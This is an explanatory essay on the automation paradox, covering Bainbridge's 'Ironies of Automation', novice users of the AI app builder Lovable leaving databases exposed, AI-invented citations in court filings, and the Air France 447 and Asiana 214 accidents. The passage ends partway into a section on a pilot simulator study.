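# The automation paradox: tools that promise to replace expertise and still require it

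## What is the automation paradox?

The automation paradox is the observation that automating a task can leave people with work that needs as much expertise as the task did, or more. Its classic statement is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about trained operators in industrial control rooms who watch a machine do what they used to do by hand. Companies now sell automatic tools to customers who never had the expertise, which raises the question of whether the paradox applies to them too.

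Lovable, a Stockholm company founded in 2023, sells one of these tools. A customer types a description of an app in ordinary language, and the software writes the code, creates the database and login page, and publishes the app on the web. Lovable's sales page *Turn your ideas into apps in minutes* carries the slogan "If you can describe it, you can build it." The company's documentation offers the service to developers and to people who have never written code. Lovable (2026) went further in June, when it announced an automatic security scan and told people who build alone that they "don't need to know what RLS policies are". RLS, or row-level security, is a set of database rules that decide which users can see or change each row of data. Without these rules, anyone who opens the app may be able to read everyone's records.

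Many apps seem to be in that state. According to Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages*, the German security firm Crissy Field collected 159,041 Lovable projects from a public web archive and examined the 34,545 that store their data in Supabase, the database service most Lovable apps use. Of these, 24,664 let visitors read database records without logging in. That figure overstates the problem, since some records, such as a shop's price list, are meant to be public. A better guide is the 7,403 sites, about a fifth of those examined, where the readable records included email addresses. One service provider's database exposed more than 1,000 passport records. Lovable replied that this was a known, industry-wide problem with the way people configure Supabase. *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates the projects to between December 2025 and September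 2026, so some predate the automatic scan, and the figures are a poor test of how well it works.

The customer in this case still has to set the tool up, check its output, and recover when it fails. These are the *remaining tasks* of any automation. Setup includes the access rules. When journalists asked about an earlier batch of exposed apps, a Lovable spokesperson said that configuration is "ultimately the creator's responsibility", as quoted in Futurism's *Vibe Coded Apps Are Spilling Users' Personal Information*. Under Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026), the user is also "solely responsible for reviewing, validating, and using any AI Output". In its security documentation, Lovable advises users to review their RLS policies often, especially before they publish, even though solo builders supposedly don't need to know about these policies.

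When an app breaks, Lovable tells users to press a repair button once or twice, then describe what they see and what they expected, and to go back to an earlier version if a recent change caused the problem. This advice is sensible for visible faults, but it helps less when customers don't know that anything is wrong. Going back to an earlier version also can't undo a leak if a stranger has already copied customers' passport numbers.

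Lovable has automated a fair amount of the checking. The scan it announced in June takes 10 to 15 seconds, looks for problems such as missing access rules, and can repair some of what it finds. A deeper scan reads the whole code in two to four minutes. The customer still has to decide when to run the deeper scan, which warnings to dismiss, whether to publish anyway, and whether the app handles the kind of data for which Lovable itself suggests hiring a security professional. Those decisions are hard to make well without some of the knowledge the tool was meant to make unnecessary.

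Economists also use "automation paradox" to mean that employment in an occupation can grow after machines take over part of its work. The paradox facing Lovable's customers, and control-room operators before them, is instead about the skill that the remaining work requires.

### The argument of 1983

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about the process industries, meaning plants such as refineries and power stations where an operator keeps temperatures, flows and pressures within bounds. Her five-page paper is an argument based on other people's studies and a few things she knew about real plants, with no experiment of her own. She uses "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

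She starts with designers who think operators are unreliable and inefficient, and so try to eliminate them. But designers also make mistakes, and these can be a major source of trouble in running a plant. She adds that people who have collected figures on this are reluctant to publish them because the figures are hard to interpret. Designers also leave operators every task that they could not think how to automate. The result is an arbitrary collection of tasks that were not chosen because people are good at them, and operators may get little help in doing them.

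In a plant, the operator's remaining tasks are to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, either call someone more experienced or take over. The paper barely covers setup, presumably because engineers have done most of it before the operator starts work, but Lovable's customer has to begin with it.

Takeover, when a person must resume control from an automatic system, requires both manual and cognitive skills. Bainbridge illustrates the manual skills with an operator moving a plant to a new output level. An experienced operator makes as few adjustments as possible and the output changes smoothly, while an inexperienced operator makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, particularly the sense of how much to adjust and when, so a once-skilled operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller may now handle the plant like a beginner.

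A rusty operator also has more trouble telling whether odd readings after an adjustment come from a fault in the plant or from the adjustment itself, and correcting a clumsy adjustment adds work. Operators tend to take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. They ought to be more skilled and less busy than average at that moment, but a long spell of automatic running makes both less likely.

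The mental side of the operator's job is diagnosis, which requires knowing how the plant behaves. An operator can only work out a response to an unfamiliar fault with that knowledge, and people recall knowledge less well the less they use it. Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject that readers passed an exam in and haven't thought about since. A classroom course is a poor substitute for practice, because operators develop this knowledge by using it and seeing what happens. They also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find this out, but someone who has to take over in a hurry starts without that knowledge.

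In 1983, former manual operators were monitoring automated plants. Bainbridge reports a concern that the plants depended on these operators' skills, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. That concern probably matters more now than it did then.

Bainbridge disagrees that watching is the easier job, one that a plant could give to somebody unskilled. Citing vigilance experiments going back to 1950, she writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The plant therefore needs an alarm to detect faults, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can even hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it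 is beyond control, which is why she wants automatic systems to fail obviously. Alarms do catch the faults somebody thought of in advance, but operators were supposed to be especially valuable for handling the others.

Bainbridge's most serious irony is about judgement. The owners of a plant install a controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is working properly. To do that, the operator must know what correct behaviour looks like, which takes special training or displays. When the computer uses more variables than a person can, and works faster and by more exact criteria, the operator can't follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this task impossible, since it's unclear what the operator is supposed to judge by if the computer was brought in because human judgement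 is not good enough.

*Verification* means finding out whether an output is correct. It takes as much knowledge as producing the output when checking means redoing the work, but it can take far less. Someone who could never find the two prime factors of a large number can multiply them on a computer and see that they fit. One product can need both kinds of verification. A restaurant owner can see at a glance whether a new app shows the right menu, but the screen doesn't show whether the database behind it would keep strangers out. *Vibe coding* is the practice of making software by describing it to an AI system and judging the result by running it, without reading the code. Its weakness is that running an app verifies only what happens to show when it runs.

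To prevent the loss of skill, Bainbridge recommends a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, if plants find that laughable, practice on a simulator. Neither prepares operators for every fault. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen, or write a procedure for it, so plants train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves. Frequent alarms at least give operators regular experience of thinking about the process, which they don't get at a plant that almost never fails. Bainbridge therefore calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

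Bainbridge's "may" is warranted because she reaches her conclusion by reasoning, without comparing plants that trained their operators more or less. Measurements of skill loss and accidents involving autopilots have since tested parts of her argument. The paper is not a case against automation. Bainbridge cites research in which people controlled a single simple loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. She wants plants to shut down automatically where that is simple and cheap. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the plant. She concludes only that automation does not necessarily remove the difficulties.

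Later writers have mostly applied the same list of ironies to new settings. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three domains to look for ironies that persist. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, use "irony" in a stronger sense, to mean a solution that makes the problem worse, and apply it to training, procedures and design as well as to automation. If they are right about training, the main remedy proposed in 1983 may also make the problem worse.

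### The user who never had the skill

The 1983 argument covers only people who could once do the job, or who at least work in a plant that employs such people. *AI and the ironies of automation* stays close to that pattern but applies the argument to office work in which a person supervises *AI agents*, AI systems that take actions, such as running code or sending email, as well as answering questions. The newer version of the paradox concerns people who never had the expertise, such as a Lovable customer who has never written code and never learned how to write access rules.

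People use the word *deskilling* for both situations, which can be confusing. It means losing an ability through disuse, as an operator might, or never acquiring it because a tool does the work, as may happen to a trainee who learns the trade with the tool always switched on. (When Bainbridge writes "deskilled", she mostly means the job and the status lost when it is reduced to monitoring. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual.) Most Lovable customers couldn't program and were never going to learn, so it would be odd to say that the tool had deskilled them.

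This difference affects which remedies are possible. Practice restores a skill that has faded, and an employer can require it, for example as an hour of manual work per shift. That makes no sense for a customer who bought the tool to avoid the manual work. The plant operator could also call a more experienced colleague, whereas the customer has to find one and pay. (Lovable keeps a directory of human experts for hire.) The customer does have more time, because a badly configured app rarely needs a response within seconds and its owner can take it offline and think. Bainbridge ends by noting that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not short of time, but the extra time helps only customers who know they have a problem.

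One reason they might not know is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own correct judgement. It differs from the wandering attention seen in the vigilance experiments. A person with automation bias may be fully alert, notice that an app shows one customer another customer's order, and still publish it because the security scan passed. The bias also occurs when someone takes the absence of a warning as proof that all is well. Experts are prone to it too, so automation bias alone does not show that novices are worse checkers. But an expert can compare the machine's output with their own judgement, whereas a novice often has no judgement for the bias to override and accepts the output because no alternative came to mind.

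The newer version of the paradox can be set out as four premises.

1. Expertise is still needed after automation. At least one of the remaining tasks (setting up, checking, recovering) takes knowledge that the tool does not supply.
2. Demand for the tool is strongest among people who lack that knowledge.
3. People who lack it miss errors that people who have it would catch.
4. The missed errors matter. They do enough harm to count against what the user gains from the tool.

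The argument holds only if all four conditions are true of the same tool and the same users, and any one of them could be false on its own. A tool might fail so rarely, or check its own output so well, that its users need no expertise. The most eager buyers might be experts who want to save time. Novices and experts might miss the same errors if those errors are subtle enough. Or a novice might miss many errors and still be better off, because the realistic alternative was a worse app or none at all. This last possibility is easy to overlook when one compares a novice using the tool with an expert rather than with the same novice without it.

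Crissy Field's scan supports the need for expertise fairly well. The firm concluded, as Cybernews quotes it, that even with an easy-to-use platform, an expert still needs to review access permissions before an app handles confidential data. The scan partly supports the premise about harm, because the exposed records were sensitive, but Cybernews describes no case of misuse. It does not bear on the other two premises, because the published counts do not separate apps by programmers from apps by beginners. People who use Supabase without Lovable make the same mistake. The security company UpGuard examined around 300,000 domains that showed signs of Supabase and found 16,326 databases with tables that outsiders could read. Some of the people who set up those databases must have known how to program.

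## Why would the people who most want automation be the least able to check it?

In the newer paradox, the people who most want automation are the least able to check it, and a lack of skill could explain both. A tool is more useful to someone who could do less without it. A programmer who knows how to write access rules saves perhaps an hour when software writes them, while a restaurant owner who has never heard of them gets an app that would otherwise not exist. People with less skill should therefore want the tool more. If spotting errors in the rules takes the same knowledge as writing them, those people are also less able to check the tool's work.

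In *Unskilled and unaware of it*, the psychologists Kruger and Dunning (1999) used grammar to illustrate why people who lack a skill can struggle to check for mistakes. Recognising a grammatical sentence takes the same skills as writing one, so somebody without those skills makes mistakes and can't see them. Many other tasks can be judged without the skill to do them. Most people can tell that a meal is bad, for example, even if they couldn't cook a better one. The extent of the paradox therefore depends largely on how many tasks take the same skill to check as to do.

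### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Working alone, a novice gets 40% of tasks wrong and an expert gets 5% wrong. A tool gets 10% wrong. The novice notices one in ten of the tool's errors, the expert notices eight in ten, and both fix every error they notice. Each user's final error rate with the tool is therefore the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that the user misses.

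| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Errors when working alone | 40% | 5% |
| Errors left with a tool that errs on 10% of tasks | 9% | 2% |
| Errors left with a tool that errs on 1% of tasks | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The first tool cuts the novice's error rate by 31 percentage points and the expert's by only 3, so the novice has a much stronger reason to buy it. But with the tool, the novice still makes four and a half times as many errors as the expert. The novice's 9% error rate is also higher than if they had hired the expert to work without the tool. Whether the purchase was a mistake depends on whether the novice could have afforded the expert. If not, the tool has removed more than three quarters of the errors they would have made.

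With the second tool, the novice easily beats the unaided expert. The two would be level if the tool erred on about 5.6% of tasks, because the novice would leave nine tenths of those errors uncorrected, which matches the expert's own error rate of 5%. Expert checking also helps less with the second tool. An expert reviewing the first tool's output leaves 7 fewer errors per hundred tasks than the novice would, but only 0.7 fewer when reviewing the second tool's. That may not justify the expert's fee unless a single error could do serious harm, such as exposing a thousand passports.

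The example makes novices look better at checking than they may be, because it assumes they never "correct" something that was right. If they spoiled one correct output in twenty, they would end up at 13.5% with the first tool, and would have done better not to check. The 40% baseline also makes the tool look too good in cases where the novice would otherwise have left the task alone. For example, a restaurant that kept taking bookings in a paper diary would have no database to leak.

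The novice will also misjudge how reliable the tool is. Someone who notices a tenth of the first tool's errors will see it fail on 1% of tasks, which is the second tool's true failure rate. The expert will see the first tool fail on 8%. The result depends heavily on the tool's reliability, and the novice will have trouble judging that.

### Buying what one cannot judge

Economists had a theory of this kind of purchase long before AI tools existed. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the idea of a *credence good*, something whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. A shopper can inspect a pair of shoes before paying and can judge a bottle of wine by drinking it, but a driver whose mechanic has replaced a part usually never learns whether the old one needed replacing.

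In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) sort the resulting problems into undertreatment (the customer needed more than they got), overtreatment (they got more than they needed) and overcharging (they paid for something they didn't get). They note that a customer who can make the diagnosis may have none of these problems. As evidence that knowledge protects buyers, they cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. This is suggestive, but doctors and their families may also differ from other people in their health or their attitudes to surgery.

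Much of this literature is about fraud, which is a poor fit for AI tools. A dishonest mechanic knows what the car needs and profits by lying about it, whereas the maker of an AI tool usually doesn't know which of its outputs are wrong. What the literature says about information does apply well. An app without access rules is a case of undertreatment, and in one respect it is harder to notice than a bad car repair, because a driver can at least tell whether the car starts, while an app that leaks data can seem to its owner to be working.

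Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that a market can keep sellers honest under certain conditions. One is that customers can verify what they received or the seller is liable for inadequate work. A Lovable customer who can't read access rules can't verify what they received, and Lovable's terms leave responsibility with the customer.

Paying more doesn't solve the problem either. Louis XV of France could afford any physician in Europe, and he died of smallpox in 1774. Some country people already believed that milkmaids who had caught cowpox were safe from the disease, but the king had no good way to tell that belief apart from the worthless remedies on offer. A buyer can pay for expertise only after working out who has it, and that takes some expertise. The same applies to hiring someone to check an app.

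In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how bad this is. He imagines a novice who has to choose between two supposed experts who disagree, and who can't become an expert before the decision is due. Much of what the experts say is *esoteric*, Goldman's term for claims whose truth the novice can't judge. He therefore looks for indirect evidence about the experts, such as how they argue, who agrees with them, their credentials and interests, and how often they have been right before. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* later described having novices assess the disputed issue for themselves as "extremely unpromising".

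Some of this evidence gets weaker when the "expert" is an AI system. Goldman thinks quick, smooth answers can be a sign of expertise, but warns that a skilled debater can give them without it. A *large language model*, an AI system trained on text that answers questions and writes prose or code on request, is quick and smooth whether or not it is right. Agreement can also be weak evidence. Goldman points out that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's credibility if they would have agreed whatever the guru said. A second AI model's agreement is worth more than that, but less than an independent expert's, because the two models have probably learned from much of the same text.

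Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence, because an esoteric claim can become easy to check later. Almost nobody can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who has watched someone make several such predictions correctly has good reason to trust that person, and some reason to trust the people that person trains or recommends. Track records help a novice judge AI tools when mistakes come to light by themselves, but they work badly for mistakes such as a leak that nobody reports. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a user's good experience may be with a version that is no longer on sale. A novice therefore probably has to rely on independent testers, and then has to decide which testers to believe.

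### Do the unskilled know that they are unskilled?

Kruger and Dunning's well-known study suggests that novices don't know their limits, and so don't know when to be careful. Across tests of humour, grammar and logic, people in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but guessed that they were at the 62nd. Improving these people's skills also made them better at recognising their limitations. Kruger and Dunning's explanation was that people who lack a skill also lack the means to notice that they lack it.

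Critics reply that much of the pattern could be statistical. People tend to think they are a bit above average, so suppose everyone guesses the 62nd percentile without having any idea how they did. Those at the 12th percentile will be 50 points too high and those at the 62nd will be exactly right, although both groups know equally little about themselves. Luck adds to the effect, because people who score very low have often been unlucky on the day, which makes their self-estimates look inflated. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) are among those who offer a statistical account, in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*. However, *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* counts dozens of replications and argues that luck doesn't explain some of the original results.

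The most useful experiment here is by McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*. They gave 151 students and graduates visual logic puzzles, each with two possible answers. They measured skill on 48 puzzles and used 90 different ones for the main test, so that luck in one part could not distort the other. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each puzzle in the main test. Poor performers were less confident than good ones, as they should have been. Their ratings distinguished less well between their right and wrong answers, but only because they had less information to go on, which they used about as efficiently as anyone else. The familiar pattern of overestimation came overwhelmingly from the scores themselves. They conclude that their results refute Kruger and Dunning's explanation.

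The automation paradox can hold without that explanation, as long as people with less skill are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which McIntosh and colleagues found. They don't have to be arrogant. The poor performers were less confident, which is mildly good news because a person who feels unsure may ask for help. But they were judging their own answers to puzzles, and a confidently worded paragraph from a machine might settle doubts that a person's own guess would not. Experiments in which people check an AI system's work test this more directly.

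### When judging is easier than doing

The main logical objection to this argument is that judging work is often much easier than doing it. Checking the prime factors of a large number, for example, is much easier than finding them. Most computer scientists believe a formal version of this claim, that a computer can quickly check solutions to some problems but can't quickly find them. People who can't lay a roof routinely hire roofers, and they learn whether the work was good when it rains.

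The objection is correct for tasks like these. It holds when the user can compare the answer with something they already have or can look up, and when a failure appears soon, does little harm, and is visible to the person who can act on it. It is weaker when the error is an omission, because the user has to know what should be there. It fails when the only real check is to redo the work, or when the user isn't sure what a good result would be. Tax advice can have all of these problems at once, and the client may not find out for years.

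Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, makes a similar distinction in university mathematics, between checks of AI output that take little, limited effort and checks that require nearly the competence needed to do the work. For instance, a student can check an integral by differentiating it, which is usually easier than integrating. Checking whether an equation correctly describes a real situation is much harder, because that depends on the assumptions behind the equation. Osano proposes that students hand over only as much as they can independently verify. The proposal is about teaching and Osano has not tested it, but it seems a sensible rule for other users too. If followed strictly, it would also rule out much of what novices want the tools for.

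Osano also discusses the pocket calculator, which people often cite to show that fears about new tools are overblown. A calculator reliably does a narrow range of things, whereas generative AI produces plausible output across all of mathematics, and a novice can't see where it stops being reliable. So the calculator's good record is little evidence that novices can use AI safely.

Legal citations need both easy checks and hard ones. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, sort the possible faults into five types:

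- the case does not exist;
- the reference leads to a different case from the one named;
- the page number is wrong;
- the quotation is not word for word;
- the case is real but does not support the point.

Anyone with a suitable database can detect the first two by looking up the case. Detecting the last requires reading the judgment and understanding what it decided, which is a large part of what lawyers train to do.

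Software can also do some of this checking. Liu and colleagues put errors of all five types into excerpts from legal briefs and gave them to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, with tools for searching legal databases and the web. It caught every non-existent case and 84% of the misrepresented ones, but only 18% of the wrong page numbers, mostly because free databases often omit the official page numbering. Newer models may well do better. A person without legal training could therefore hand over much of the checking, but would be left with the errors the model missed, which are likely to be harder to see.

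### Invented citations in court

Invented case citations are one of the few errors by AI users that public institutions record in large numbers. Language models sometimes cite court decisions that don't exist, and people include these citations in court filings. The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York federal court penalised two lawyers and their firm in June 2023. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps a database of court decisions worldwide that deal with AI-invented material. It held 979 cases when its newest entry dated from 26 January 2026. Of the 50 newest entries at that point, 30 involved people representing themselves, 18 involved lawyers, one involved a Californian prosecutor and one involved an Indian judge.

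Pfefferkorn (2025), *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, used the database to study 114 American cases up to October 2025 in which lawyers had filed such material or were suspected of it. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, half were lawyers practising alone and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Only 11 were firms with more than 25 lawyers, including two with over a thousand. The same download contained another 160 American cases involving people without a lawyer.

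The pattern in Canada is more lopsided towards people representing themselves. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, searched published decisions from January 2024 to 10 March 2026 and found 111 in which courts flagged non-existent cases. The person responsible was self-represented in 87 of them, or 78%. Of the 111 decisions, 7 were from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026. Courts found or presumed that AI was the source in 82 and did not settle whether it was in the rest.

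These figures count errors that reached a court, which depend on how well people check AI's work as well as how often they use it. The high share of people with no legal training and lawyers with little support could mean that these groups use AI more, which would fit the demand premise, that they check it less well, or both. In the illustrative example, suppose that novices and experts use the first tool equally often. Nine errors get through in every hundred of the novices' tasks and two in every hundred of the experts', so novices account for 82% of the errors with no difference in demand. The Canadian figure is close to this by coincidence.

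Base rates are also missing. Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as "dominated by small and solo practices" but gives no figure for their share of court work. If small firms wrote 90% of all the briefs that lawyers file, the same as their share of the bad ones, their briefs would be no more likely than others to end up in the sample. If they wrote 70%, their briefs would be nearly four times as likely to end up there. The comparison should be with filings rather than firms, because a count of firms treats a thousand-lawyer firm the same as a solo practice, and big firms do a lot of work that never reaches a court. The figures for people without lawyers have the same gap, since neither count gives their share of all filings or how many of those filings involved AI.

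The lawyers' cases have another weakness as evidence for the paradox, because even a lawyer in a one-person practice has the expertise to look up a case in a minute or two. Pfefferkorn attributes the failures to heavy caseloads, thin support, trouble at home and a widespread failure to understand that AI tools can get things wrong. Many of these lawyers lacked knowledge of the tool rather than of the law. Specialist products didn't prevent the problem either. Of the 34 cases that identified the software, 18 involved ChatGPT, but six involved AI tools from Westlaw, a commercial legal database built for professionals.

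Cost, rather than ignorance, may explain why people without lawyers use AI. Macintosh Zheng says many of them represent themselves and use AI because they can't afford a lawyer. In a sense this supports the demand premise, which says only that demand is strongest among people who lack the knowledge, whatever the reason. But many of these people never had the option of an unaided expert who errs on 5% of tasks, so the relevant comparison is with what they would have done without AI. Some would have filed a worse document or lost their case by not responding. Nobody has counted how many of them AI has helped.

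Having little money can also leave people with a worse tool and make its work harder to check. Liu and colleagues gave about a hundred legal drafting tasks to each of eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, invented or garbled 6.6% of its citations, which was worse than some of its predecessors. The drafts averaged about ten citations each. If errors are independent, roughly half of drafts with ten citations would contain at least one bad one at that rate. Many American judgments are available only through expensive subscriptions, so a litigant who wanted to check the citations might not be able to.

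Canada offers a partial test of this last explanation, because anyone there can use CanLII, a free database of most of the country's court decisions, to check whether a case exists. People without lawyers still make up 78% of the Canadian count, so a lack of access to judgments can't be the main reason for those cases. More likely, people don't know there is anything to check. As Macintosh Zheng points out, a litigant who doesn't know that AI can invent cases will certify in good faith that the citations are real. Checking takes no legal skill, but a person has to know that it's necessary, and not knowing this is a milder lack of expertise than the theory describes. A one-sentence warning on the screen might remedy some of it, but wouldn't remedy an inability to read access rules.

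Finally, the counts include only the errors that somebody detected and a court wrote about. Macintosh Zheng calls the Canadian total a floor, partly because 54 of the 111 decisions don't identify the fictitious cases. The uncounted errors probably aren't a random sample. A person without a lawyer often faces an opponent whose lawyer will look up the citations. An experienced lawyer who uses AI carelessly may weed out the invented cases but leave in a real case that doesn't quite support the point, which is harder to spot. Both would exaggerate novices' share of the errors. A judge may also leave a struggling litigant's bad citation out of the decision, which would understate that share. It's hard to say which matters more.

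A cleaner test of demand would compare the same people on subjects they know well and subjects they don't, with the cost of the tool held constant. Hayati, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come fairly close in *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research*. They gave 15 researchers free access to ChatGPT for one to two weeks in the summer of 2025. All the researchers worked across two fields, such as machine learning and virology, and most were much less confident in the second. The researchers relied on the AI to fill gaps in the less familiar field, where they were less equipped to verify its answers. In their home field, they examined its answers more critically and found it harder to hand over the work that mattered most to them, such as spotting a new idea. Hayati and colleagues call this an expertise paradox, in which the output was hardest to verify when the researchers most needed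 it.

Each person appears on both sides of the comparison, so differences in income or temperament can't easily explain the result. That makes it better evidence about demand than any of the court figures. But the study had only 15 participants, nearly all of them doctoral students, who judged for themselves whether the AI had helped. Hayati and colleagues also required at least half of each participant's goals to address interdisciplinary needs, so some of the demand for help with unfamiliar material came from the study's design.

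## What did autopilots in aircraft and cars show?

Airline pilots have supervised automatic systems for decades, and when that supervision fails, investigators usually find out why in great detail. Carmakers have since given a similar job to customers with no training for it. Comparing the two helps show how much of the automation paradox comes from a lack of expertise and how much from the difficulty of watching a machine that rarely goes wrong.

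### What an autopilot leaves to the crew

Passengers use the word "autopilot" for several systems, which Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) describe in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. A flight management computer stores the route as a list of points, with a course, altitude and speed for each leg, and tracks the aircraft's position. A flight director calculates the pitch and bank needed to follow the route and displays them to the pilots. The autopilot itself moves the controls, and an autothrottle adjusts the engines. Another system checks for faults and suggests remedies. Pilots can use some of these systems without the others, for example by steering by hand while the autothrottle controls speed.

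Automation still leaves the crew three tasks. They enter the route before departure. During the flight, they are supposed to check the computer's work, for instance by roughly calculating for themselves where to start the descent. If the automation disconnects or does something unexpected, they have to fly the aircraft themselves.

### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 and crashed into the Atlantic less than four hours later, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers took 23 months to recover the flight recorders. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, published its final report in July 2012.

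At about 2:00 the captain left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots took over. The one flying was 32 and had 2,936 hours of experience. His colleague was 37 and had more than twice as many. The Airbus A330 was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet when ice crystals, most likely, blocked the probes that measure airspeed. What followed took less than four and a half minutes:

- 2:10:05. The autopilot disconnects, and then the automatic thrust control does too. The flight computers also drop a protection that normally keeps pilots from stalling the aircraft. The younger copilot says he has the controls, and pulls the nose up.
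- 2:10:16. His colleague says they have lost the speeds. The nose rises to 11 degrees and the aircraft climbs. The colleague asks him several times to descend, and he lowers the nose somewhat, but the climb continues.
- 2:10:36. The speed display on the left side is correct again after 29 seconds. The aircraft has lost about 50 knots.
- 2:10:51. The stall warning starts to sound and continues for 54 seconds. The copilot sets take-off thrust and pulls the nose up again.
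- 2:11:42. The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.
- 2:14:28. The recording ends.

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and the remedy is to lower the nose. The crew never worked out that they had stalled. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning, and its design made the stall harder to recognize. Below 60 knots, the computers treated the measured angle as invalid and silenced the warning. When one copilot briefly lowered the nose, the speed readings and the warning came back, as if he had done something wrong.

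The BEA describes the original fault as a "simple" loss of airspeed information, for which pilots had a procedure based on holding suitable pitch and thrust settings. Neither copilot called for that procedure. In under a minute, their inputs had taken a flyable aircraft outside the limits of normal flight.

The BEA's findings suggest that these pilots' deskilling came more from never learning a skill than from forgetting how to fly. All three had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008–2009 training season, but neither copilot had any high-altitude training in that procedure or in flying by hand. The pilots were experts by ordinary standards but close to novices at the one task they had to take over from the autopilot.

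The BEA puts only part of the blame on the pilots. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but no cockpit message made this clear to the crew. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings before and failed to apply the procedure, and the industry had not noticed the pattern and dealt with it. Airbus and Air France had also decided to fit a different probe, and the first modified aircraft was ready on 30 May, the day before Flight 447 took off. If the probes had not iced up, the crew's weakness in handling lost airspeed readings would not have mattered that night.

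### Asiana 214

The pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 thought the automation was still working, whereas the pilots of Flight 447 knew it had stopped. The Asiana Boeing 777, with 307 people on board, struck a seawall at San Francisco airport in clear weather on 6 July 2013, and three passengers died. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, describes the sequence of events.

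The pilot flying was an experienced airline captain converting to the 777, with 33 hours on it, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*. Next to him sat a 777 captain on his first flight as an instructor, and a third pilot was observing. The aircraft approached the runway too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode, but the aircraft started climbing because he had earlier set a higher target altitude. He switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it no longer controls speed, and none of the three pilots noticed.

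At 500 feet the aircraft was at the correct speed of 137 knots, but its engines were at idle and it was slowing quickly. It was also descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. The airline's rules required the crew to abandon such an approach. They realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and slow, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do it.

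The Asiana pilot told investigators he had thought the autothrottle was "always working", The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing*. Because he believed this, he stopped checking his speed for at least 24 seconds, and the instructor didn't check it for at least 17, according to the trade publisher Informa Markets.

NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) identifies two separate weaknesses that contributed to the accident. First, the pilot had a "faulty mental model" of how the autopilot and autothrottle interact, and Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had both explained the systems inadequately. Second, he lacked practice at flying the 777 by hand. Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and according to NTSB's *Operational Factors*, its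 pilots usually left the autopilot on until they had descended to 1,000 feet. The NTSB thought that if the pilot had flown manually more during his training, he would most likely have noticed the speed falling and added power.

The misunderstanding matters for the paradox because it concerns knowledge that nobody needed before the automation existed. A pilot of an older aircraft had to manage speed, but the Asiana pilot also had to know which combinations of switches would make the aircraft do it for him. Under a rule that is hardly obvious, for example, the autothrottle would have gone back to holding 137 knots if both flight directors had been off at the same moment.

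The pilot also told investigators he had felt stressed beforehand about the approach, his first outside a simulator without the radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway. He knew roughly where he was weak, as the less skilled puzzle-solvers did in the study by McIntosh and colleagues. That didn't help, because he was worried about the landing in general rather than the autothrottle.

### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

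Accidents are a poor guide to what ordinary pilots can do, since investigators only study the crews that crashed. Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a NASA simulator for about five hours each. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. A copilot carried out their instructions but offered no advice.

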